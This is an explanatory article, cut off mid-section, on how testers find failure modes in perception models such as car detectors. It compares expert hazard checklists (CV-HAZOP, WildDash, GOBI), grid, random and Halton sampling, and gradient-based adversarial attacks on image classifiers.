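# Finding Where Perception Models Fail: Expert Knowledge, Grid Search and Adversarial Attack

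## What counts as a failure, and three ways to look for one

A perception system is a trained model that turns sensor data into an estimate of what is in the world, such as a label for a photograph, the positions of the cars in a lidar scan, or a sentence describing the inside of a vehicle. Developers usually judge such a model by its average score on a test set, a collection of inputs with known correct answers that they kept out of training. The average doesn't show where the errors fall. A detector that finds 98 of every 100 cars may miss the other two roughly at random, or it may miss nearly every car in one part of the road when the sun is low. An error that recurs under a condition we can describe, such as low sun, is a failure mode. Engineers can address it, for example by collecting more images in low sun, adding a second sensor, or keeping the vehicle off the road at that hour.

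Testers look for failure modes in three main ways. In expert enumeration, people who know the domain list conditions likely to cause trouble, such as glare or snow over lane markings. In a parameter sweep, testers pick quantities to vary (the sun's angle, the distance to the car ahead) and run the model at points chosen in advance across the parameter space, the set of all combinations of those quantities' values. In adversarial search, an algorithm uses the model's responses so far to choose each new input to try to make the model fail.

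In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) ran two car detectors on 1,000 variants of an image made by placing a Honda Civic on a picture of a country road. SqueezeDet, a network designed for driving, generally did well but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. Yolo, a general-purpose detector, got worse with distance and had a blind area on the far left. Each blind spot is a failure region, a connected part of the parameter space in which the model fails. This small sweep used only one car and one background, so it can't show how far either blind spot extends to other scenes.

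### Wrong outputs and harmful ones

Not every wrong output matters. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake. A camera and an image classifier detect obstacles, and a controller brakes so that the car always stays more than 2 metres from whatever is in front of it. One misclassified image showed a vehicle too far away to be a hazard. Another showed a vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that the mistake could lead the car to break the 2-metre rule.

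To separate such cases, they first analyse the braking system without the real classifier, once with a stand-in that is always right and once with a stand-in that is always wrong. If the car stays safe even with the always-wrong stand-in, classification errors in that situation are harmless. If it breaks the rule even with the always-right stand-in, the fault is elsewhere in the system. They search for misclassified images only in the remaining situations, where the outcome depends on the classifier. They then check each image they find in a closed-loop test of the whole system, where the model's output controls the vehicle and so determines what the camera records next.

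Whether a miss counts as a failure also depends on the purpose of the test. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands outside the range of the car's sensor. Counting the miss against the perception software would be unfair, because the software received no data about the pedestrian. In a test of the whole vehicle, the same miss is a valid finding about the hardware.

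### Where the correct answer comes from

A tester who generates a new input also needs a correct answer for it. This usually comes from a human label, the internal state of a simulator, or the assumption that a small change to an image leaves its old label valid, and each of these can be wrong in a different way.

Some apparent model failures are errors in the human labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the labels of 50,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, against a later relabelling from scratch. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the 1,892 images where none of the 66 classifiers in one group matched the original label. Only 11% of those images were clear hard cases, with a correct label, a single object, and no classifier naming anything that was actually there. Any procedure that keeps the inputs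 a model gets wrong also keeps inputs with bad labels, and Guo found that the share of bad labels rises as the filter gets stricter.

In object detection, missing labels are the more common problem. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated KITTI, a set of driving images, and the number of labeled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of the increase comes from small or half-hidden objects, some in regions that the first annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". The number of missing boxes drops from 22,710 to 961 when counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and on which annotators strongly agreed. A correct detection of one of those 961 objects may still be counted as a false alarm.

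A simulator holds the exact position of everything in the scene, including things the camera cannot see. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) found that CARLA, a driving simulator, outputs boxes for objects hidden behind buildings, so a detector that rightly reports nothing there would be counted as missing them. *nuCarla* (2025), a dataset from the same simulator, avoids this problem by placing a second virtual camera at the exact position of each ordinary one. The second camera gives every object its own pixel value, and the dataset includes an object only if its value appears in at least one of six views.

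Some of the correct answers a simulator supplies are less reliable than an object's position. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) render drivers and passengers in a car cabin and ask a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, what is there. The correct answers are the settings that produced the scene, such as belt off, baby on board and driver happy. "Happy" means certain coefficients of a face model. A person viewing the image might well choose another word, and a model that gave the same answer as that person would be marked wrong.

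The answer can also be right while the image is unlike anything a real camera would record. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, thought a simulator good enough for testing planning or control might still be unsuitable for perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects take a lot of work to reproduce. Repeating a failing test in other simulators is a partial remedy. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it recurs in three different simulators. This rules out failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, but not those caused by a shortcoming all three share.

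The last source of answers is the assumption that a small change leaves the label alone, so that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after faint noise is added. This is usually safe, but a change that is numerically small can still alter what a person sees. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a way of altering images slightly so that people change their answer, and counts an attempt as successful when more than 70% of human raters agree on a new label. The earlier *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested several models on such images, made from handwritten digits. Models trained to resist small perturbations agreed with people less often than the others. A test that kept the old labels would have marked the resistant models' unchanged answers correct, and would have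 marked a model wrong for changing its answer as people did.

### Choosing the axes and choosing the points

Once an output can be scored, the tester still has to decide which quantities to vary (the axes of the parameter space) and which points to try along those axes. These two decisions are easy to confuse. Grids, random draws and search algorithms are ways to make only the second.

The axes may be semantic parameters, which describe the scene (pose, weather, lighting), or the pixels themselves. With semantic parameters, a rendering function $\gamma$ turns each setting $m$ into an image $\gamma(m)$. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a three-dimensional space, made up of a car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's contrast, which replaces the vast space of all possible images. Somebody has to choose which parameters to vary. *Analyzing and Improving Neural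 Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) points out that pixel attacks avoid this choice because all pixels are equal and any of them may change, whereas it is unclear whether scene parameters are similarly uniform.

Grid search and adversarial attack usually depend on expert knowledge too, because an expert chooses which conditions to vary. If a failure depends on a condition that nobody included, testing more points will not reveal it. For example, a sweep at a fixed time of day would give little warning that shadows mislead an aircraft-taxiing network. Some methods try to reduce this dependence on the expert's choices. *SeFaR* (2026) generates images by varying attributes that a user supplies, such as a vehicle's colour and type, then uses a question-answering model to look for features in the failing images that the user never specified.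 However, those images still come from a search that began with the user's attributes.

### What a grid costs

The simplest way to choose points is grid search, which fixes a set of values for each parameter and tries every combination. The number of tests is the product of the sizes of those sets. Ten values for each of six parameters make a million tests, which take eleven and a half days at one second per test. A seventh parameter makes it ten million tests and nearly four months. A grid is practical when there are few parameters. Small rotations and shifts of an image have three parameters in total, and 775 points are enough for a useful grid over them.

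Random sampling has a different cost. If a failure region takes up a fraction $p$ of the parameter space, each uniformly random test misses it with probability $1-p$, so the chance of hitting it at least once in $k$ tests is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $k = 300$ this comes to about 95%. Random testing only partly avoids the grid's explosion in the number of tests. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, but regions tend to take up a smaller share of the space as parameters are added. For example, a region that covers a fifth of the range of each of six parameters has a volume of $0.2^6$, or 0.0064% of the space, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 47,000 random tests. A grid with five evenly spaced values per parameter would be certain to hit it with 15,625 tests.

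The formula also helps interpret a search that finds no failures. If 300 random tests all pass, a failure region filling 1% of the space probably doesn't exist. But the tests would have had only a 3% chance of hitting a region filling 0.01%, so the result is almost no evidence about one that small. These percentages are also fractions of the parameter space the tester defined, and a region that fills 1% of that space might account for much more or much less of real driving.

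### A failure that falls between grid points

The grid did best in the comparison above because the failure region was equally wide in every direction. Many failure regions are much narrower in some directions than in others. For example, glare may cause a detector to fail at any distance but only in a narrow band of sun angles, and a grid can miss that band if it falls between grid points.

A third way of placing points, the Halton sequence, avoids both the rows of a grid and the clumps and gaps of random draws. The $k$-th value of the first parameter is $k$ written in base 2, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, so it becomes 0.011, or 3/8 (*Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation*, 2019). The second parameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the primes. Such sequences are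 "low-discrepancy", meaning that the share of points in any box in the space stays close to the box's share of the volume.

Suppose a tester can run 16 tests over two parameters, sun angle and distance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A four-by-four grid uses the values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 for each parameter. The model might fail in a band of sun angles, or in a small square of sun angles and distances.

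| Sampling method | Fails at sun angle 0.40–0.60, any distance (20% of the space) | Fails at sun angle and distance both 0.40–0.60 (4% of the space) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | no hits | no hits |
| 16 random points | 97% chance of a hit | 48% chance of a hit |
| First 16 Halton points | 3 hits | no hits; the 22nd point is the first |

The grid misses a fifth of the space because its 16 tests include only four different sun angles, while the Halton points include 16. A five-by-five grid would include the value 0.5 and catch both failures, but the tester can't know that beforehand. The finer grid also shares no points with the coarser one, so the tester would have to run all 25 tests from scratch. With random or Halton sampling, the tester can add new points to the ones already tested.

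Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, simulated this kind of comparison at larger scale. The paper is about choosing training settings for neural networks, but the simulated task was to hit a hidden box filling 1% of a three- or five-dimensional space. When the box was a cube, some grids were the best method, though most were the worst. When the box was elongated, no grid was competitive. Sobol points, which are related to Halton points, hit the box a few percentage points more often than random draws, most clearly between 100 and 300 tests.

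Grids waste tests on parameters that turn out not to matter. If only one of six parameters affects the failure, a million-point grid tries just ten values of it, while a million random or Halton points try a million. Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Critical Hyper-Parameters*. They also note that for any fixed sequence, including Halton's, one can construct a function whose low values the sequence never finds. Shifting all the points by a random amount fixes this in the long run. They advise assigning the lowest primes to the parameters that matter most, since each axis fills evenly only once the number of points exceeds its prime. An expert therefore has to decide which parameters those are. With many parameters, the primes grow large and the points take too long to spread evenly, so *Low discrepancy sequences* (2015) describes Halton points as useful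 only in low dimensions.

### Letting the model's responses choose the next test

None of these schemes uses the model's earlier results to choose the next test. Adversarial search does so systematically. For example, if a detector's confidence falls as a car moves left, it would make sense to try further left. Besides their sweep, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model to the scores seen so far. This model predicts the score at every untried point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next test is the point where the predicted score minus a multiple of the uncertainty is lowest, so the search covers both points with low predicted scores and points where the prediction is uncertain.

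Sorokin and Friedl use a genetic algorithm on their car-cabin scenes. It keeps the scenes that the vision-language model described worst and makes new ones by changing single features (such as seat belt on to off) or combining two scenes. It also rewards scenes for differing from earlier ones, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure. It reached up to 10 times the failure rate and up to 3.6 times the coverage of random scene generation. Because the algorithm selects difficult scenes, its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary cars. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

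Neither sweeps nor this kind of search works when the axes are pixels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has $299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$ values. A grid with only two settings for each would need $2^{268{,}203}$ tests, a number with more than 80,000 digits. The gradient makes pixel attacks possible. It is the list of derivatives of the model's loss (a number measuring how wrong its output is) with respect to every input value. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives all 268,203 derivatives.

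Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in a form that covers most such methods:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss, and $\delta$ the change to the image. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the tester allows, for instance all those that move no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. These changes are assumed to be small enough to preserve the label. If $\mathcal{S}$ is too large, some of the "failures" will be images whose correct label has changed.

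For small changes the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of derivative times change. With each change limited to $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction its derivative points:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. Each change may be invisible, but their effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the derivatives were equally large, the typical combined effect of random changes would be $\sqrt{268{,}203}$, or about 518, times smaller. That is why random noise rarely fools a classifier that a gradient attack (adversarial search that follows these derivatives) fools easily.

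A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back into the allowed set if it has left. Mądry and colleagues restarted this attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered closely. They took this to suggest that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They also conceded that an isolated input with a much higher loss could still exist, so a gradient attack that finds no failure does not prove that the model is safe.

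Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attack as one made with minimal knowledge, often only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. A company testing its own model normally has white-box access, but an outside tester often does not. The outsider can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and try the resulting images on the target. Estimating the gradient directly, by changing one value at a time, would take 268,203 extra queries for a single step in pixel space, but only six for a step in a space of six semantic parameters.

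The same objective also works for semantic parameters. The attacker maximises $L(\theta, \gamma(m), y(m))$ over scene settings $m$. The correct answer $y(m)$ has to change with the scene, since a car that moves needs a new bounding box. If the renderer is differentiable, the attacker can backpropagate through it to the scene settings. Otherwise, the attacker has to use black-box search.

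## Expert hazard checklists for cameras and roads

Without prompts, engineers who list what might confuse a camera tend to write down what they have already seen. Safety engineers in other industries use prompts to help a group think of other hazards. The best-known scheme is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which began at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain in the 1960s. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) describes the procedure. A team from several disciplines goes through a plant part by part and applies standard guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", to each important parameter. For the flow in a pipe, "no" might suggest a blockage, and "reverse" might suggest liquid running back into a tank. The team then works out what could cause each deviation, what it would lead to, and which safeguards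 already exist.

*CV-HAZOP*, published by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues in 2015, brought the method to computer vision to help choose test images. There are about $10^{739{,}811}$ possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, so a tester can only try representatives of broad classes, and nobody knows how to define a class such as "all images that show a tree" mathematically. *CV-HAZOP* therefore defined the classes in words, as a list of "visual hazards", which are elements of a scene or camera known to be difficult for vision algorithms.

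### From a beam of light to 947 entries

A HAZOP starts from a model of the system, such as a drawing of the pipes and vessels in a chemical plant. Zendel and colleagues used the path of light as their model. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air or fog, strikes one or more objects, and reaches a camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes some of the light's information about the scene to be lost.

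They split this path into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, the interplay of several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each hazard goes under the location where the loss first occurs. For example, a pole hidden behind a truck goes under the interplay of objects, even though the mistake only appears in the algorithm's output.

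Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and the particles in it. The team combined each parameter with each of 17 guide words. Seven of these are standard in any HAZOP, and the team added five about space (such as "close/remote" and "spatial periodic") and five about time (such as "faster/slower"). This gives $52 \times 17 = 884$ combinations.

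At least three authors covered each location. For every combination, each author wrote down at least one meaning if there was one, then the consequences, then the hazards that could result, and the authors compared and merged their answers. Some combinations had no meaning (for example, "close" doesn't sensibly apply to a camera's electronics), while others had several. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

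Some of these entries are easiest to follow in stereo vision, the task on which the team first tried the list. Two cameras sit side by side, and an algorithm finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted sideways. If that shift, the disparity, is $d$ pixels, the distance to the point is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the gap between the cameras.

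The location "object", the parameter "texture" and the guide word "no" together mean an object without texture, such as a plain white wall. The consequence is that the object looks uniform. The hazard is that the algorithm can't find reliable matches, because every patch of wall in the left image looks like every patch in the right one.

For several objects, the parameter "positions" combined with the guide word "spatial periodic" describes objects at regular intervals. These look like a repeating pattern, so the algorithm may confuse one object with another. Suppose $f$ is 700 pixels, $B$ is half a metre, and a picket fence stands 10 metres away. The correct disparity is 35 pixels. If the pickets are 10 centimetres apart, the pattern repeats every 7 pixels, so disparities of 28 and 42 match about as well as 35. The algorithm may then place the fence at 12.5 or 8.3 metres.

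The third example, from inside the camera, combines the parameter "aperture" with the guide word "where else", which covers anything that might appear in an unexpected place or arrive from an unexpected direction. Light reflecting between the lens elements can project the outline of the aperture onto the sensor, creating a ghost image that the algorithm may mistake for an object. Few people would think of this if asked to name difficult road scenes, which is a reason to work through the guide words.

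### Whether the listed hazards make images harder

To check whether the list's 947 entries correspond to real difficulty, six vision experts reviewed them for stereo vision. They judged 552 not applicable and 106 impossible to verify from existing test images, which left 289. They then looked for these in three standard datasets and drew rough outlines around the affected areas. Two editions of Middlebury, a collection of indoor scenes, contained 34 and 57 of the hazards, and the KITTI driving images contained 76.

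Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was missing or off by more than two pixels. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than over whole images, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. As controls, they also measured error rates in plain boxes around the same spots and in boxes of the same size placed at random. The random boxes had error rates similar to those of whole images, so the small size of the areas did not explain the higher rates inside the outlines.

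Both of those extremes come from KITTI, where a laser scanner supplies the correct distances for only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines. The scanner, like the cameras, works poorly on reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces, so many of the most hazardous pixels could not be scored. The experiment also did not compare experts using the list with experts working without it. Experts using the list found areas harder than random ones, but they might have picked equally hard areas by eye. The result is more direct evidence that experts can recognize difficult areas than that the guide words help them.

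Two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues reported that the generic entries were too loose, since different analysts interpreted the same entry quite differently. They rewrote the list for stereo as 117 entries, with one agreed description for each and no duplicates. "Medium / less / transparency", for example, became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. They searched five groups of datasets and found 14 to 16 of the hazards in each group and 48 different hazards across all five. Fifty hazards appeared in none of the groups, including pollen or small leaves filling the air, dried mud on one of the two lenses, a cracked lens, and a rainbow in the mist.

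This time they ran a larger set of algorithms, including the neural network MC-CNN, and sorted the frames by the share of badly wrong pixels. In every dataset and for every algorithm, frames with a listed hazard were over-represented among the hard frames and under-represented among the easy ones. The pattern is this clear partly because the analysts were told that, when several images showed a hazard, they should choose the one that showed it most strongly and over the largest area. The study is therefore good evidence that severe cases of these hazards are hard, but weaker evidence about mild cases, which are more common. The paper calls for test series in which each hazard grows gradually until the algorithm fails.

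### WildDash: a road dataset built from the list

To fill the gaps in existing datasets, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues published a new one, *WildDash*, in 2018. They adapted the list to semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a label such as road, car or person. Real footage rarely contains enough examples of each entry, and a blurred picture doesn't show whether motion or poor focus blurred it. They therefore merged the entries into ten groups, such as blur, overexposure, particles in the air, and a visible bonnet (hood). They picked about 1,800 frames from dashcam videos on YouTube and narrowed these down to a public set of 70 and a hidden benchmark of 156. They rated the severity of each of the ten hazards in each frame as none, low or high.

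Testing on WildDash revealed a weakness that an ordinary test set had not. A network trained on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes, scored 63.8 on Cityscapes' own validation images but 15.4 on WildDash. A second network, trained on 18,000 images from around the world, scored 29.8 on WildDash. These scores are the mean intersection over union, which is the area that both the network and the annotator gave a label, divided by the area that either gave it, averaged over all labels.

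Splitting the second network's scores by hazard shows which entries mattered for it. The table gives six of the ten groups.

| Hazard | Score, none | Score, low | Score, high | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Visible bonnet | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
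| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

Overexposure nearly halved the score. Images with severe blur, on the other hand, did better than images with none, and so did images with partly hidden objects. The impact figures obscure this. They follow the formula

$$r = 1 - \frac{\min(\text{low},\ \text{high})}{\max(\text{none},\ \text{low})},$$

which can never be negative, because the "low" score appears in both the minimum and the maximum. Any random dip between the groups therefore looks like harm. Zendel and colleagues concluded that each hazard had a strong influence, but the table supports that for perhaps half of the ten. With 141 ordinary images in the benchmark, some of the differences may also be chance, or may come from whatever else the blurred images had in common. As for particles, the authors suspect that mixing fog and heavy rain with light snowfall in one group muddied the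 result.

The other 15 images in the benchmark are negative tests, on which a network should lower its confidence or mark its output invalid. They include an aquarium, a close-up of an anthill, and an upside-down street scene. On upside-down images, the network wavered between road and sky at the top of the picture, apparently because it had learned that sky is usually there.

Zendel (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, later automated part of the selection by using experimental classifiers that recognise visual hazards to pick difficult frames for a larger successor, WildDash 2. Training on the added data improved results on visually challenging scenes.

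### GOBI: guide words for the road, checked against recordings

CV-HAZOP concerns the loss of visual information, but many dangerous road situations involve no such loss. A camera may record a smoking manhole clearly, and the system may still fail to predict that the cover is about to fly off. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) presents GOBI, a method that covers this wider range of hazards.

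GOBI replaces the parameters of a design with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of what a road environment contains: roads and signs, vehicles, pedestrians and animals, foreign objects, weather, nearby buildings, festivals and protests. The analyst combines its terms with nearly 100 guide words, such as "unsecured", "illegal", "oversize" and "exploding". Combining "exploding" with "manhole" gives "exploding manhole", a hazard that New York's fire department responded to nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018. For each condition that passes a plausibility check, the analyst works out causes, warning signs and a proper response. In this case, the car should detect smoke from the cover, keep its distance, and watch for the cover falling back down.

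The next step is to search the internet for recordings of the condition, mostly from dashcams, and annotate them. People upload what is unusual, so the footage is a biased sample of driving, but the bias helps here. In one clip from a motorway in Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts, and the truck throws up dust, loses control and crosses the median into oncoming traffic. The annotation lists 11 hazardous conditions in less than four seconds of footage.

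Czarnecki reports 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. About 100 came from the first pass with guide words. Analysts found the other 250 or so, roughly 70% of the total, while searching for and studying recordings. The paper doesn't mark the origin of each condition, so readers can't tell what kind of hazard analysts tended to miss when using the guide words. Many conditions in the catalogue look hard to deduce at a desk, such as ice falling from a bridge, the drum of a cement mixer coming loose, and a pedestrian on a pogo stick, but any of these could have come from either source.

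The 70% is a rough measure of what deduction missed. It may be too high because a more patient first pass might have found more conditions. Fine subdivisions also inflate the count, since the catalogue has 11 separate manhole conditions and six involving aeroplanes. The figure may be too low because recordings also miss conditions. For example, nobody may have filmed an earthquake from a car crossing a bridge. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two independent catches. The same method cannot estimate how many conditions both searches missed, because the search for recordings began with the conditions that the guide words had produced.

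### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Car makers have a formal reason to draw up such lists. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. But a camera and its network can still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun when neither has a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers such failures and mentions machine learning as a case where it is particularly relevant. In the standard's terms, the network's poor performance in low sun is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition in a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

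The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. It covers known and unknown hazardous scenarios in separate clauses because they need different work. For a known scenario, the developers can write a test, change the system, or restrict where it operates. For unknown scenarios, they can only search for them, for example in long test drives, and estimate how many remain. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive testing standards association ASAM, the case for safety is that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown unsafe one.

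A hazard list helps mainly by moving scenarios from unknown to known. It does not establish whether they are hazardous for a particular vehicle. ISO's 2021 draft of the standard uses the term "potential functional insufficiency" for a weakness that has not yet been shown to be capable of leading to hazardous behaviour. Until someone tests the vehicle in a listed scenario, the checklist entry can point only to a potential insufficiency.

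The second part needs a rate, which test driving can provide but a list cannot. If test vehicles cover a million kilometres of representative roads without meeting a hazardous scenario missing from the list, such scenarios probably occur fewer than three times per million kilometres, with 95% confidence. The list is still needed to determine which encounters count as new.

### How far a list can be complete

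In 2015, Zendel and colleagues described their checklist as exhaustive and proposed measuring a dataset's completeness by the share of relevant checklist entries it contains. The checklist is exhaustive in the sense that the procedure visits all 884 combinations of parameters and guide words, so nobody can skip one by oversight. But people chose the 52 parameters and 17 guide words and decided what each combination meant. Zendel and colleagues also called the list unfinished and expected it to grow. Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, puts it at over 1,000 entries. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify the completeness of any safety analysis before a system goes into use, because some failures appear only in incidents. Czarnecki makes no claim to completeness and calls the GOBI catalogue inherently open-ended. Its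 entries include downed power lines and pressurised fire hoses, both of which robotaxis had already driven over.

The proposed measure of coverage depends on how finely the checklist divides hazards. By the 2015 count, KITTI contained 76 of 289 relevant hazards, or 26%. By the 2017 count, it contained 14 of 117, or 12%, even though that study included a second edition of KITTI. The percentage fell because the analysts had merged entries and tightened the rules for what counted as an example. The measure also gives every hazard equal weight, so sun glare counts as much as a pair of parallel mirrors.

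Checklists also cover combinations of hazards poorly. Real events often involve several hazards at once, as the burst tyre in Ontario did, but GOBI's 347 conditions make about 60,000 pairs and nearly 7 million triples, too many for any team of experts to go through by hand. A list is still useful, because a sweep or a search algorithm can combine the hazards on it.

The main limitation of these checklists is that experts write them without examining the network under test. The two car detectors in the sweep by Dreossi and colleagues had blind spots in different parts of the same road scene, but a checklist written beforehand would be the same for both. It might well include "object in an unexpected position", but experts could not predict those particular positions from the physics of light or the layout of roads. The positions result from training, and retraining may change them. Hand-written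 tests also miss hazards that their writers overlook.

This independence from the model is also the method's main advantage. Experts can write a list before there is a network to test, and the list remains valid when developers replace the network. It also links failures to causes, so if a network does badly on overexposed images, an engineer knows to look at the camera's exposure control. The designer of a sweep can also use the list to decide which axes to consider.

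### Language models as authors of the list

A year of expert time is expensive, and language models can suggest hundreds of hazards. Czarnecki used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to propose conditions in the first pass and to draft the analyses. About 70% of the catalogue came later from recordings, so the first pass missed many conditions even with the models' help. He still considers skilled people essential for annotating the recordings, because vision-language models often misidentified objects or missed important cues, especially in fast or cluttered scenes.

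Other evidence on quality is mixed. Siddique cites one study in which 64% of the models' answers in a hazard analysis contained something useful, and another in which four models carried out a HAZOP and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 hazard analyses from industry. The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk. They scored at most 0.20 out of 1 for the chain of events leading to the harm, often because they left out a critical detail of the scenario, and at most 0.26 for assigning the official risk level. All the cases concerned a single malfunction, a car that accelerates unintentionally, so the results may not apply to conditions that confuse a camera.

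When experts use a model to extend a checklist, they can tolerate a low share of valid suggestions if they can discard the rest quickly. Siddique is more worried that engineers who begin with a machine's list will spend time verifying it, adopt its categories, and come to doubt any hazard it omits. Suppose an engineer alone would find 70% of the hazards and the model 50%, independently of each other. Working separately, they would find $1 - 0.3 \times 0.5$, or 85%. If the engineer reads the model's list first, and this halves the chance of noticing anything it lacks, together they find $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.35$, or 67.5%, less than the engineer would have found alone. These figures are only an illustration, and Siddique's argument is also a theoretical model, which draws on research into automation in other fields and doesn't measure hazard analysis. An easy remedy is for experts to write their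 own list before consulting the model.

Another approach restricts the language model to filling in a grid. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses a related method, STPA, which looks for unsafe commands in a control system. Ordinary software creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and the language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from silently skipping a combination, much as the 884 combinations did for the CV-HAZOP team. It also has the same limit, because the language model proposes the controllers and commands, and any it leaves out get no slot.

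Connecting the checklist to a test may be more useful. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write scenarios as structured files, the Unity 3D engine runs them, and the framework records which triggering condition exposed which weakness. An entry in the checklist then comes with evidence about a particular system. The scenarios place objects on a coarse grid, which suits conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and one object hiding another. Testing for lens glare or motion blur would require realistic images.

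## Small rotations and shifts: grid search against gradients

A hazard checklist may include "camera mounted slightly crooked" or "object off centre", but the experts who write it cannot say which angle or offset will make a particular network fail, so testers have to search for it. Because there are so few quantities to vary, they can use a grid, random draws or a gradient attack. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compares all three over the same parameters on the same image classifiers. The networks are old, but the comparison is still instructive because the gradient attack, which works so well on pixels, was the least effective of the three.

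### Three parameters and three searches

Each test rotates an image about its centre by an angle $\theta$ and then shifts it by $\delta u$ pixels in one direction and $\delta v$ in the other. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

After a rotation or shift, the new positions rarely line up with whole pixels, so the software interpolates between neighbouring pixels. It also fills the empty corners with black. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32), and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs at 299 by 299. A person would normally still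 recognise the object, so the original label still applies.

The grid search tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles ($5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$), and counted an image as a failure if the network got any of them wrong. The random search, called worst-of-10, drew ten settings and kept the one on which the network did worst. Both searches need only the network's outputs.

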